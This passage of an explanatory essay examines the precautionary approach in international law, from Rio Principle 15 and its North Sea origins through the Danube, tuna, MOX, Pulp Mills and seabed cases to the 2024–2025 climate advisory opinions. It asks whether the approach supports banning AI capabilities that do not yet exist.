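# The precautionary approach in international law and the case for banning AI capabilities that do not yet exist

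## What does the precautionary approach say, and where does it come from?

The precautionary approach is a rule of international environmental policy. Where an activity threatens serious or irreversible harm, governments may not put off acting merely because scientists are still unsure. States adopted the rule's best-known wording in 1992 with pollution and the loss of nature in mind. The same problem of acting before there is proof arises in a newer dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people want governments to ban certain AI capabilities before anyone has built a system that has them. Others raise the prematurity objection, that it is too early to ban capabilities that do not yet exist. Does the precautionary approach lend authority to such a ban? The law might permit a ban, require one, or only make one easier to justify, and these claims are easy to confuse.

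### The wording of Principle 15

Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which came out of a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, calls on states to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities", to protect the environment. Lawyers mostly argue about its second sentence, which applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Where such a threat exists, "lack of full scientific certainty" shall not serve as an excuse for putting off "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

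The damage has to be grave, so a factory that turns a stream cloudy for an afternoon falls outside the rule. The "or" in "serious or irreversible" means the rule covers severe harm that nature could repair in time as well as permanent harm. Judges have sometimes narrowed the rule by replacing "or" with "and". In a 2009 judgment against Romania, the European Court of Human Rights wrote of "serious and irreversible damage", in the translation that Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois (2019) give in *The Role of International Law in the Promotion of the Precautionary Principle*.

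The approach also requires a threat, but the drafters did not define how much evidence is needed to establish one. The Dutch environmental lawyer Trouwborst, in *Prevention, Precaution, Logic and Law*, reads state practice as requiring "reasonable grounds for concern". In the Geneva Environment Network's *Precaution from Rio to Johannesburg* (2002), Laurence Boisson de Chazournes, a law professor at Geneva, asks for a minimum of knowledge, meaning scientific results that show some degree of consistency. Much of the argument about AI capabilities that nobody has built is about where this threshold lies.

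Scientists almost never reach full certainty about anything, and the drafters of the phrase "lack of full scientific certainty" did not specify a percentage. The phrase therefore covers both a harm that researchers have almost proven and one that only a few experiments suggest.

Principle 15's requirement that measures be "cost-effective" is weaker than it looks. *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), an analysis for the European Parliament's research service, distinguishes cost-effectiveness analysis from cost-benefit analysis. In a cost-benefit analysis, officials ask whether the benefits of a measure exceed its costs. In a cost-effectiveness analysis, they first decide how much risk to accept, then look for the cheapest way to reach that level. On this reading, a government may choose a very strict goal under Principle 15 as long as it does not pursue the goal wastefully. Trouwborst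 doubts that general international law requires even cost-effectiveness in the strict economic sense. He replaces it with proportionality, which requires a measure to match the probability and gravity of the risk.

"According to their capabilities" means that the rule requires more of some states than of others. Boisson de Chazournes lists human, financial, economic and technical means as the measures of capability. A rich country with a large chemicals agency cannot use a shortage of staff as an excuse in the way a poor country can.

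Principle 15 is limited to "environmental degradation" and does not mention machines, wars or elections. But states and courts have also applied precaution to human health. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, takes account of risks to human health as well as the environment, and the European Union's court applied precaution to mad cow disease in 1998. It is less clear whether precaution can be extended to AI.

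Principle 15 rules out one reason for delay. A government that would rather do nothing about a suspected pollutant may not justify this by saying that the science is unfinished, but it may still argue that the damage would be slight, that every available measure is wasteful, or that it lacks the means to act. If it does act, Principle 15 does not specify whether it should monitor, label, cap or ban the pollutant. Bourguignon reports that most experts agree precaution does not call for any specific measure such as a ban. *Precautionary principle* (2021), by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, describes responses ranging from gathering information to prohibiting a substance outright, and leaves the choice to legislators. Someone who argues for a ban on the basis of Principle 15 therefore needs a separate argument for choosing a ban over other measures.

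### Precaution and prevention

Prevention, the duty to avert harm when the risk is already established, is older and less controversial than precaution. Leaded petrol illustrates the difference. Refiners added lead to petrol from the 1920s to the 1990s, and researchers now associate children's exposure to lead with brain damage at high doses and cognitive disorders at low ones. A government that bans leaded petrol today is practising prevention, because the harm and its cause are known. Banning it in the 1920s, on early warnings alone, would have been precaution.

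The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 study of a century of such failures, uses a finer scale. It uses "risk" for cases where both the effect and its probability are known, as with asbestos since 1965. It uses "uncertainty" where the effect is known but its probability is not. For example, people knew that antibiotics in animal feed could make bacteria resistant, but not how likely this was to affect people. It uses "ignorance" where nobody has even thought of the harm, as was the case before 1974 with the gases in refrigerators, which no one suspected of destroying the ozone layer.

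The agency wants governments to prepare even for ignorance, for instance by treating a chemical's persistence as a warning sign and by not letting one technology take over a whole market. But it is hard to see how Principle 15 could extend that far. It refers to "threats", and a government has nothing to act on if nobody has imagined the threat. Dangerous AI capabilities that people have described in some detail are not a case of ignorance in this sense, though how close they come to uncertainty is open to dispute.

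Some experts doubt that precaution and prevention can be kept separate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, repeats the European Commission's concession that nobody can draw a sharp line between them, because science always involves some doubt. Trouwborst thinks that precaution has absorbed prevention altogether in international environmental law. He reasons, plausibly, that a rule that demands action despite uncertainty also demands it when the harm is certain. Boisson de Chazournes disagrees and treats uncertainty as a necessary condition of precaution. The disagreement matters mainly when someone has to say what the law requires, because hardly any lawyer disputes that a state must avoid causing known damage across its borders, while the legal standing of precaution against uncertain harm is still disputed.

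### Three strengths of the rule

People who invoke precaution often mean different rules, which Bourguignon sorts into minimal, median and maximal readings. To see how they differ, suppose a firm sells a new waterproofing spray for coats. The spray damaged fish eggs in three of four laboratory studies. Nobody has found harm in a river, and a field study that could settle the question would take six years.

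On the minimal reading, which is the rule in Principle 15, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. If the firm asks the environment ministry to wait for the field study, the ministry cannot use the missing study as a reason to delay. It may still leave the spray on the shelves for other reasons, such as that the affected streams are few and would recover quickly.

Under the median reading, uncertain evidence of harm can justify action. The three laboratory studies count in favour of restricting the spray, even though they do not fully establish a link between the spray and dying fish. If the firm sues, it cannot win merely by pointing out that the link is unproven. But the ministry has to present the studies, and without them it would have no case. The ministry may also decide against a restriction, because the median reading does not require one.

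Under the maximal reading, the spray stays off the market until the firm shows that it is safe, and the ministry has to show nothing. If the field study gives ambiguous results after six years, the prohibition continues. Lawyers call this a reversed burden of proof, and its effect depends heavily on what the firm must prove. Bourguignon's version requires the firm to prove the absence of hazard, which no firm could do for any product. Under a workable version, the firm has to show only that the spray is acceptably safe. The same logic leads to a moratorium, which is a prohibition that lasts until someone meets a stated condition. Boisson de Chazournes regards moratoriums as the extreme case of precaution.

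Critics and defenders of precaution can both be right, since they are talking about different rules. Bourguignon observes that critics mainly attack the maximal reading. They argue that absolute certainty is impossible, so a regulator could use the rule to block any activity, and that a society that applied it strictly would have gone without antibiotics and vaccines. Defenders mainly have minimal readings in mind. They argue that companies often do not pay for the damage they cause, and that waiting for full proof leaves everyone else to pay.

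Even sympathetic writers disagree about whether precaution includes a reversed burden of proof. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *The Precautionary Principle* presents the reversed burden as part of what precaution means, but Bourguignon finds that more authors treat it as one possible consequence. Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois add that, as of 2019, no international court had derived a reversed burden from precaution. A demand that nobody build a certain kind of AI system until its makers prove it safe is the strongest form of precaution, and its supporters cannot derive it just by quoting Principle 15.

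### From German air to Rio

The usual account of the precautionary approach begins in West Germany in the 1970s, where officials preparing laws on air pollution worked with a *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight. A 1976 German statement, quoted in English by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, says that policy must do more than ward off imminent hazards and repair damage. It must also protect natural resources and make demands on them with care. This idea is broader than a rule about proof, because it concerns planning ahead and leaving a margin. *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994) follows Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen in tracing it to a German notion of good household management from the 1930s.

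Sources disagree about where the approach began. IISD, drawing on the lawyers Beyerlin and Marauhn, traces it to Sweden, whose Environmental Protection Act of 1969 reversed the burden of proof for hazardous activities, so that the authorities could step in or even ban an activity because of the mere risk of harm. Franz Perrez, a Swiss official who introduced the Geneva volume, mentions a scholar who traces it to American court decisions. Several countries probably arrived at similar ideas at about the same time.

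The strictest international wording came early, in the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), which passed by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. Under its eleventh paragraph, the proponents of an activity that is likely to pose a significant risk to nature must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. Where the possible harms "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". This is close to the maximal reading of the precautionary approach. Most countries voted for it, but they gave up little by doing so because the charter was not binding.

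Regulators around the North Sea had long assumed that the sea could absorb a certain amount of waste and render it harmless. The Caribbean Environment Programme explains that the water kept getting worse despite controls on dumping and on pollution from land, which cast doubt on this assumption. Ministers from eight countries and the European Commission met in Bremen and promised timely preventive measures in the North Sea Conference's *Declaration of the International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1984). They agreed that governments should strictly limit emissions at source, for safety's sake, where knowledge was insufficient.

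Three years later, in London, ministers used the word itself, accepting in the North Sea Conference's *Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1987) that a precautionary approach to the most dangerous substances may require action before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" has established a causal link. They aimed to cut the inflow of persistent and toxic substances by about half between 1985 and 1995. For dumping they went further. From January 1989 nobody was to dump material in the North Sea unless there was no practical alternative on land and the competent international bodies had seen proof that it posed no risk. The document therefore combined a median rule for discharges with something like a maximal one for dumping. At The Hague, the North Sea Conference (1990) pledged to act on persistent and toxic substances "even where there is no scientific evidence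 to prove a causal link".

Rio's Principle 15 was worded more weakly than the ministers' 1990 pledge because it added conditions about cost and capabilities. But it had far wider reach, since states from around the world adopted it, whereas the pledge came from a handful of wealthy neighbours. Negotiators also copied Principle 15, and by 2009 Trouwborst counted more than sixty multilateral treaties that included precaution or had given rise to rules on it.

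Lawyers have debated the word "approach" since it was chosen in 1992. According to IISD, some governments prefer it to "principle" because it carries less legal weight. Perrez considers the dispute over-politicised and fruitless. Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois accept that negotiators choose their words deliberately, but find the practical difference mostly symbolic. EU law uses "precautionary principle", which has a firmer legal footing there than in international law generally.

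### What makes a rule binding

This history doesn't settle whether a state breaks the law by ignoring Principle 15. The answer depends on what makes international rules binding when there is no world parliament to enact them.

A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. Customary international law forms when states generally follow a practice because they regard it as law, and it binds all states without any signature. The standard example is the duty not to damage the environment of other states, which appears as Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration. Trouwborst notes that lawyers almost universally count this duty as custom.

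The Rio Declaration and the World Charter for Nature are both soft law, meaning declarations and resolutions that states adopt without making them legally binding. Such texts can still matter a good deal, since negotiators and judges borrow from them, and a binding instrument can turn them into obligations by referring to them. Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois give the example of the regulations on deep-seabed prospecting, which require states that sponsor mining companies to apply a precautionary approach "as reflected in Principle 15". This makes the principle binding on those states.

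Courts often make such points in advisory opinions. An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question from a body with the authority to ask it. It does not decide a dispute or bind anyone, but governments and other courts give it considerable weight as a statement of the law. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, confirmed in a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that the duty to avoid cross-border damage had become part of international law.

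Due diligence, finally, describes how much a duty demands. A state that owes due diligence must make the best efforts the circumstances call for, but it does not have to guarantee the result. When a chemical plant poisons a river that flows into a neighbouring country, the government may still have met its duty if it licensed the plant properly, inspected it and enforced its own rules. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated precaution as part of due diligence, so a state sponsoring seabed mining may not disregard a risk merely because the science is incomplete.

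## Is the precautionary approach binding on states?

By 2010 states had relied on precaution in four well-known international disputes, but the judges never declared that it binds states in general. They responded to scientific uncertainty mostly by applying older, less disputed duties. In 2011 a panel of judges in Hamburg went further in an opinion about deep seabed mining, and most later argument about the legal force of precaution starts from that opinion.

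### Four cautious cases

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build dams on the Danube for electricity, flood control and easier shipping. Hungary stopped work in 1989 because its government feared harm to the groundwater and wetlands along the river and to Budapest's drinking water. Czechoslovakia went ahead alone and diverted the Danube into a canal on its own territory. The International Court of Justice ruled on the dispute in *Case concerning Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), with Slovakia in Czechoslovakia's place.

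Hungary relied mainly on necessity, a plea that excuses a state for breaking an obligation when it has no other way to save an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. It also argued that the precautionary principle had widened the old duty not to damage a neighbour's territory into a duty to prevent damage, and that this duty barred performance of the treaty.

The judges took the scientific doubts seriously but still ruled against Hungary. They held that uncertainty alone could not establish a peril. A state that pleads necessity has to show that the danger was real at the time, not just possible. They also thought that Hungary had other ways to protect its water, so it had no right to stop work. The Court found that Czechoslovakia had no right to put its diversion into operation, and it told both sides to carry out the treaty in the light of what had happened since 1989. It added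 that they should give new environmental norms proper weight when they reassessed the power plant's effects, but it did not decide whether precaution was one of those norms.

Hungary lost on a narrow point. It wanted precaution to release it from a specific treaty commitment to a neighbour, and the law of necessity is deliberately strict because otherwise any state could escape any treaty by citing a worry. A government without such a commitment could have abandoned a dam on its own land for any reason.

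Two years later Australia and New Zealand did better against Japan. The three countries had divided up an annual catch of southern bluefin tuna, but in 1998 and 1999 Japan caught more than its share under what it called an experimental fishing programme. Japan said the extra fishing would show whether the stock could recover and would do it no further harm. Australia and New Zealand started an arbitration. They also asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which hears disputes under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for provisional measures until the arbitrators could meet. These are temporary orders that protect the parties' rights, or the marine environment, while a case is pending. One measure the two countries requested was that all three countries act consistently with the precautionary principle.

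In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), the judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea wrote that the parties should act "with prudence and caution", but did not use the phrase "precautionary approach". They said they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but ordered measures as a matter of urgency. By 18 votes to 4, they held the countries to the annual catches last agreed (5,265 tonnes for Australia, 6,065 for Japan and 420 for New Zealand) unless all three agreed otherwise. By 20 votes to 2, they barred experimental fishing unless the other countries consented or the catch counted against those limits.

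In the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's twentieth-anniversary volume (2018), Vladimir Golitsyn, the Tribunal's president in 2016, said that "prudence and caution" in effect means the precautionary approach. This seems right as a description of what the judges did, because they acted on evidence they could not settle. But all three governments agreed that the stock was at its lowest level in history and that this was a cause for serious concern. They disagreed about whether existing limits were working and whether the extra fishing would make things worse. The order is therefore weak authority for acting against a kind of harm that nobody has yet observed. The order also lasted only a year, because in August 2000 the arbitrators decided they had no jurisdiction and revoked it.

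Ireland tried a stronger argument in 2001. The United Kingdom was about to start up the MOX plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. Ireland asked the Tribunal to have the plant's authorisation suspended. It argued that once plutonium entered the plant, discharges into the sea would follow, with irreversible consequences, and that the precautionary principle required the United Kingdom to demonstrate that no harm would arise. This would have reversed the burden of proof in the form that is hardest to satisfy. The United Kingdom replied that the risk of pollution was infinitesimally small and that Ireland had failed to prove that there would be serious harm.

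The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea did not rule on the burden of proof. The arbitrators who would hear the full case were due to take over shortly, and the judges saw nothing urgent enough to justify stopping the plant before then. They also recorded a British assurance that starting the plant would bring no additional shipments of radioactive material by sea. They then unanimously ordered measures that Ireland had not requested, requiring the two governments to exchange information about possible consequences for the Irish Sea, monitor the risks and devise measures against pollution as appropriate. The judges again gave "prudence and caution" as their reason, but this time they required only cooperation.

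Argentina raised the question of the burden of proof again in the *Pulp Mills* case, which the International Court of Justice decided in 2010. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on its bank of the River Uruguay, a border river that the two countries manage under a 1975 treaty, the Statute. Argentina argued that the Statute took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to establish that the mill it had built by then would not cause significant damage. The Court answered that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" to interpreting and applying the Statute but did not reverse the burden of proof, so Argentina had to prove its allegations. On the evidence, the judges found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and notify Argentina, but not its duties to protect the river.

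Two other findings in *Pulp Mills* have mattered more. The Court explained that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, against private as well as public companies. It also held that general international law now requires a state to assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border, although each state decides what the assessment contains. A state can be required to do this assessment before anyone knows whether the project will cause damage, so the duty already covers part of what people want from precaution.

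### The 2011 seabed opinion

The seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which lawyers call the Area, holds metal-rich nodules. The Convention on the Law of the Sea set up the International Seabed Authority, which controls mining there. A private company may explore the Area only if a state that has joined the Convention sponsors it. In 2008 two companies, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga, applied to explore sites set aside for developing countries.

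Nauru then began to worry about how much it might have to pay for damage. It had fewer than 10,000 people and a gross domestic product of $34 million, according to *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, a note by the lawyer David Freestone for the American Society of International Law. In 2010 Nauru told the Authority that a state that mines on land generally risks only what it already has, such as its own natural environment, whereas a developing state held liable for damage in the Area might lose "more than it actually has". It wanted judges to say how far a sponsor could limit that risk. The Authority's Council replaced Nauru's detailed questions with three general ones: what duties a sponsor has, how far it is liable if the company breaks the rules, and what measures it must take.

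The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has a separate chamber for disputes about the Area, called the Seabed Disputes Chamber. All eleven of the Chamber's judges joined the advisory opinion *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). The opinion was not binding, but it was the first in which an international court examined Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration as a source of legal duties.

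The Convention makes a sponsor responsible for "ensuring" that its company follows the rules. The Chamber read this as a duty of due diligence, which a sponsor meets by passing suitable laws and supervising the company. The standard can change over time, since measures that were once diligent may fall short after new scientific findings. The judges also held that it must be "more severe for the riskier activities". Prospecting, a preliminary search for deposits, is generally less risky than exploration under a contract, which is less risky than commercial mining. A government's duty to take more care when it licenses a more dangerous activity does not depend on whether it accepts Principle 15.

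The Chamber then considered the sponsor's direct duties. The Authority had issued regulations on exploring for nodules in 2000 and for sulphides, metal deposits around undersea hot springs, in 2010. Both refer sponsors to Principle 15, and the judges confirmed that this reference makes the soft-law principle binding on sponsors. The reference has this effect only because the Convention's members had given the Authority power to make rules.

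An obligation created this way applies only to what the regulations cover. The Chamber noted that the regulations covered prospecting and exploration for two kinds of mineral, and said it expected the Authority to repeat or develop the approach when it regulated commercial mining and other minerals. The Authority did include precaution in its 2012 regulations for cobalt-rich crusts.

The judges pointed out that Principle 15's wording on the gravity of the damage and the cost of the measures also limits the obligation. They accepted that the clause on capabilities may make the duty stricter for rich sponsors than for poor ones, but thought that the standard ultimately depends on the scientific knowledge and technical capability a state actually has. Nauru may have hoped for general leniency, but the judges held all sponsors to the same standard on every duty without such a clause, since companies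 from rich countries would otherwise set up in poor ones to enjoy lighter rules.

Up to this point, the Chamber was carefully interpreting texts that states had accepted. It then held that precaution is also "an integral part" of a sponsor's general duty of due diligence, even where the regulations do not apply. This duty covers situations in which scientific evidence about an activity's scope and possible harm is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A sponsor that disregarded those risks would breach its duty. As support, the judges cited the tuna order, in which the Tribunal called for prudence and caution when it could not assess the evidence.

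French (2011), a British professor of international law, explains in *From the Depths*, his study of the opinion, that sponsoring states now have to apply precaution to everything they sponsor in the Area, although governments had written it into only two sets of regulations. French thinks most lawyers will find this reasonable because precaution was already so much a part of the system, but he also warns that judges take a risk when they push the law forward too quickly.

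He is more troubled by the phrase "plausible indications of potential risks", because the Chamber dropped the requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible and gave no reason. Suppose a company's test vehicle stirs up a cloud of sediment. One survey then finds fewer sponges down-current, a second finds no change, and nobody knows how long any loss would last. Under Principle 15, the sponsor could argue that there is no threat of serious or irreversible damage yet. Under the Chamber's wording, it could hardly ignore the first survey and might have to demand more monitoring before the next test.

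French considers two explanations and finds neither convincing. The Chamber might have meant a looser kind of precaution that applies only within due diligence, but it called this the precautionary approach without distinguishing the two. Or it might have wanted a stricter test for a fragile and little-known environment, but then it is odd that the regulations simply refer to Principle 15 and that the standard contract requires precaution only "as far as reasonably possible". He concludes that the phrase is at best an unfortunate way of saying the same thing and at worst a source of confusion.

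The two wordings are easier to reconcile than French suggests, because "plausible indications" can be read as describing how much evidence a state needs before it must pay attention, and "serious or irreversible" as describing how grave the harm must be before Principle 15 rules out delay. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights combined the two in a 2017 advisory opinion, when it told states to act on plausible indications that an activity could cause severe and irreversible environmental damage. But this reading leaves open what makes an indication plausible, and the Chamber offered no example.

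Under the opinion, precaution set conditions on mining in the Area but did not forbid it. A sponsor had to put the precautionary approach into its national law, make its company assess the environmental impact, and supervise the work. A sponsor that had taken all necessary and appropriate measures would not be liable if its company still caused damage. Some had argued for strict liability, under which a state pays whether or not it was careless, but the judges rejected this as contrary to the Convention's text. Less than six months later, on 19 July 2011, the Authority's Council approved the applications that Nauru and Tonga had sponsored. During the debate, Germany reminded members that sponsors needed laws for "active supervision" of their companies. Sponsors remained free to adopt stricter environmental rules than the Authority's, and no state had to sponsor a company.

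The Chamber did strengthen the position of anyone seeking to enforce these duties. Normally only an injured state can claim compensation, which is a problem when the damage is to an ocean floor that belongs to no one. The judges suggested that any state party to the Convention might be entitled to claim, because sponsors owe all of them a duty to protect the environment of the high seas and the Area.

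Finally, the judges looked beyond the seabed and observed that more and more treaties and other instruments included the precautionary approach, many in the words of Principle 15. They said that this "has initiated a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law", and found further support in the Authority's regulations and in the *Pulp Mills* remark that precaution "may be relevant". The Chamber thus found only a trend towards custom, and French points out that it reached even this tentative finding by summing up trends, without examining in detail what states do and why. It also took the *Pulp Mills* remark as a hint that precaution might already be a general rule, although the International Court of Justice had mentioned only the interpretation of one treaty between two neighbours.

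### Is there a customary rule?

The answer matters most for states that stay out of treaties. The United States, for instance, has never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea, so that treaty's duties for sponsoring states do not bind it, but a customary rule of precaution would.

Several judges have thought that precaution was already customary law, or close to it. When New Zealand challenged French nuclear tests in the Pacific in 1995, Judge Palmer wrote in dissent that the norm behind precaution "may now be a principle of customary international law relating to the environment". In 2006, Judge Vinuesa, dissenting at an early stage of *Pulp Mills*, called precaution "a rule of law within general international law as it stands today". Trouwborst takes the same side, as do Philippe Sands and Jacqueline Peel, who wrote a standard textbook on the subject. Elsa Kelly, a judge of the Hamburg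 tribunal, found a "fair amount of agreement" that Principle 15 has become custom, but added that states interpret it differently and apply it differently in each sector.

Doubters start from that concession. If states apply precaution strictly to one activity and loosely to another, the common practice that custom requires is hard to identify. It is also unclear what would count as breaking a rule that specifies neither when nor how a state must act. In 1969 the International Court of Justice held that a treaty provision can become custom only if it is the kind of norm that could form the basis of a general rule of law, and doubters can argue that precaution is too vague for that. In the MOX case Judge Wolfrum, more neutrally, called its customary status "still a matter of discussion". The American lawyer Daniel Bodansky went further, writing that a government lawyer who used the supposed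 customary norms of environmental law to predict what states will do would be committing malpractice. His remark concerns environmental custom as a whole, so it would count against much more than precaution.

Pedersen (2014), in *From Abundance to Indeterminacy*, thinks that both camps misunderstand precaution and custom. He accuses those who consider precaution binding of "precaution spotting", which means collecting mentions of the idea and treating them as proof of a rule. But the texts they collect can contain different rules. Principle 15 applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage, while a 1996 protocol on dumping waste at sea calls for preventative measures whenever there is reason to believe that the waste is likely to cause harm, without specifying how serious the harm must be. A count that includes both is therefore weaker evidence for either rule than it seems.

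Pedersen argues that the deniers overlook the difference between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, because anyone with a speedometer can tell whether a driver has broken it. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, which a court has to apply to the road, the weather and the traffic. Deniers expect precaution to work like a speed limit and reject it when it does not. But the duty not to harm other states' environment and the duty to assess environmental impact are also standards. Nobody can say in advance exactly how much damage is "significant", and the International Court of Justice expressly declined to specify what an impact assessment must contain. Lawyers still accept both duties as custom. Pedersen's explanation, which he admits is perhaps cynical, is that the Court has confirmed those two duties but not yet precaution.

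He concludes that lawyers can identify custom in more than one way. Some look mainly at what states do, and others give more weight to the rules states declare. Declarations support precaution more strongly than conduct does, so much of the disagreement over whether precaution is custom is about what custom is. This is persuasive, but it makes showing that precaution is custom somewhat less useful. If precaution is a customary standard, every state has to take it into account, but a court may still find that almost any reasonable response satisfies it.

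The arbitration that prompted Pedersen's article shows that the status of precaution can matter little in practice. India was building a hydroelectric plant on the Kishenganga, a river that flows into Pakistan, and planned to divert the river's water through a tunnel into another tributary. Pakistan objected under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, arguing among other things that the diversion would damage the river downstream and that the arbitrators should take a precautionary approach. In a partial award of February 2013, the arbitrators allowed the diversion but required India to keep a minimum flow in the river. They accepted that a state building on this scale has a duty to prevent significant environmental harm, or at least to mitigate it.

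In the final award, that December, the arbitrators set the minimum flow at nine cubic metres per second and refused to adopt a precautionary approach. They reasoned that doing so would make them policymakers who weigh environmental change against other priorities, and would let environmental concerns override India's treaty right to divert the water. Their authority extended only to mitigating significant harm. Because of the uncertainty, they allowed either country to seek a new figure seven years after the diversion began. They did not need to decide whether precaution was customary law, since an express treaty right would have prevailed either way, much as the 1977 treaty had prevailed over Hungary's fears for the Danube.

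### What a state could be held to by 2023

A government that licensed an activity in 2023, while scientists disagreed about whether it might do grave damage abroad, had to do whatever was required by any precaution clause that covered the activity in a treaty it had joined. Sponsors of seabed exploration, for example, were bound by such a clause. Without such a treaty, the government still had customary duties, confirmed by the International Court of Justice, to use due diligence to prevent significant damage across its borders and to assess the impact of projects that risked such damage. If the activity threatened the sea, it also had to cooperate with the neighbours who might be harmed.

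A claimant could then try to bring in precaution through due diligence, arguing that if a diligent sponsoring state may not ignore plausible indications of risk on the seabed, a diligent government may not ignore them elsewhere. This argument is strong and does not depend on whether precaution is itself custom. But the Chamber's opinion was non-binding and addressed only sponsoring states, and the International Court of Justice had not taken the same step by 2023. Judges returned to the question in the climate opinions of 2024 and 2025.

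The claimant could not have obtained a ban by citing precaution alone. Kelly reads Principle 15 as allowing states to act under scientific uncertainty but not requiring them to, and the cases fit that reading. The tuna order came closest to a prohibition, but it was a temporary cap on catches from a stock that everyone agreed was in trouble. The claimant also could not have made the government prove that the activity was safe, since the Tribunal had avoided that argument in the MOX case and the International Court of Justice had rejected it in *Pulp Mills*. A government that had studied the risk, set conditions and monitored the activity would probably have won.

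These cases did little to restrict a government that wanted to ban the activity on its own territory. Hungary lost because it had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a dam, and Pakistan could not use precaution to take away a right it had granted India in 1960. Unless a treaty prevented it, as trade agreements sometimes do, a state could ban an activity at home without relying on Principle 15.

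## How did the climate opinions of 2024 and 2025 treat uncertain harm?

Between May 2024 and July 2025, three international courts gave advisory opinions on what states must do about climate change. All three went further on precaution than the judges in the tuna and MOX cases, and the International Court of Justice made precaution part of a duty that binds every state. But climate change is an odd test of a rule about uncertainty, because scientists had already measured much of the harm and governments had accepted their findings.

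### The law of the sea tribunal

In 2021 Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu founded a commission of small island states whose main job was to request advisory opinions, according to *Request for an Advisory Opinion*, a journal case note. In December 2022 the commission asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what the Convention on the Law of the Sea requires its members to do about greenhouse gases. ITLOS gave its opinion in 2024. The Convention mentions neither climate change nor precaution.

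According to the ITLOS press release, the judges found unanimously that greenhouse gas emissions from human activity are pollution of the marine environment. The Convention defines pollution as whatever people put into the sea that harms it or is likely to harm it. Because this definition includes potential harm, the judges held that the precautionary approach is "implicit in the very notion of pollution of the marine environment". States do not need scientific certainty before they regulate greenhouse gases, and they must apply the precautionary approach where certainty is missing.

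The Convention's definition of pollution extends to likely harm, but this gives weaker support for acting on harm that researchers merely suspect, because harm can be likely without being scientifically doubtful. If records show that one storm in three washes oil from a depot into a bay, the harm is only potential, but everyone understands the risk and ordinary prevention already covers it. The definition still helps claimants because it binds all 170 members of the Convention, so they don't need to show that precaution is customary law. The judges repeated the 2011 remark about a trend towards custom but did not say whether precaution had become custom.

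Like the seabed judges, they also required states to exercise due diligence that grows with risk, and they added that risk depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm. A leak that will almost certainly dirty a beach for a week and a small chance of killing a coral reef can therefore both call for care. The judges gave no method for comparing such cases, but they did not need one for greenhouse gases. Both the probability and the severity were high, so they concluded that diligence had to be "stringent". It could be even more stringent where pollution reaches other states, although poorer states may do less than rich ones.

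One sentence on precaution in the 2024 ITLOS opinion is stricter than the 2011 seabed opinion on which it is modelled. The seabed judges had said that a sponsoring state fails in its duty if it disregards plausible indications of risk. ITLOS said that a state also fails if it does not "adequately account for" the risks of activities under its control, even when the evidence of their probability and severity is insufficient. A ministry that commissions a study of a risk, reads it and then does nothing has not disregarded the risk, but it may well have failed to account for it adequately. The ITLOS sentence also leaves out the words "plausible indications". The judges surely did not mean that states must account for every risk that somebody can imagine, but they did not restate the lower limit there.

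The opinions were more cautious about letting scientists decide what the law requires. Some participants argued that states must take every measure needed to keep warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Others replied that this would turn scientific information into a legal obligation. The judges called science crucial but held that states should weigh it together with other factors, such as the climate treaties and their own means.

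### The Inter-American Court and irreversible harm

Chile and Colombia put questions about climate change to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in January 2023. The court received more than 260 written observations, held hearings in Barbados and Brazil, and published its opinion on 3 July 2025. The opinion treats climate change as a human rights issue and recognises a right to a healthy climate (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025).

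The court had already asked states for precaution in its 2017 opinion. The new opinion raised the level of care to what Celorio (2025), in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*, calls an "enhanced due diligence standard". The judges took their science mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate research for governments. CEJIL's *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the Climate Emergency* (2025), a summary by a human rights organisation, reports that the judges warned that warming above 1.5°C could set off tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change, such as the loss of an ice sheet, keeps going by itself. Researchers are much less sure where these thresholds lie than that the planet is warming. The judges still treated the danger as a reason to cut emissions rapidly. This is probably the clearest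 case in the three opinions of judges asking states to act on a harm that may not happen.

The court declared a new peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, against causing irreversible harm. States cannot contract out of such a norm, and a treaty that conflicts with it is void. The usual examples are the prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture. Descriptions of the new norm differ in breadth. I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* describes a prohibition of human conduct that causes massive and irreversible harm to the vital balance of the ecosystem. Barristers at Blackstone Chambers summarise it as an obligation not to cause irreversible damage to the climate and the environment. A quarry that wiped out the only population of a rare orchid would break the rule as the barristers describe it, but it would hardly cause the massive harm to an ecosystem's balance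 that I-CONnect describes.

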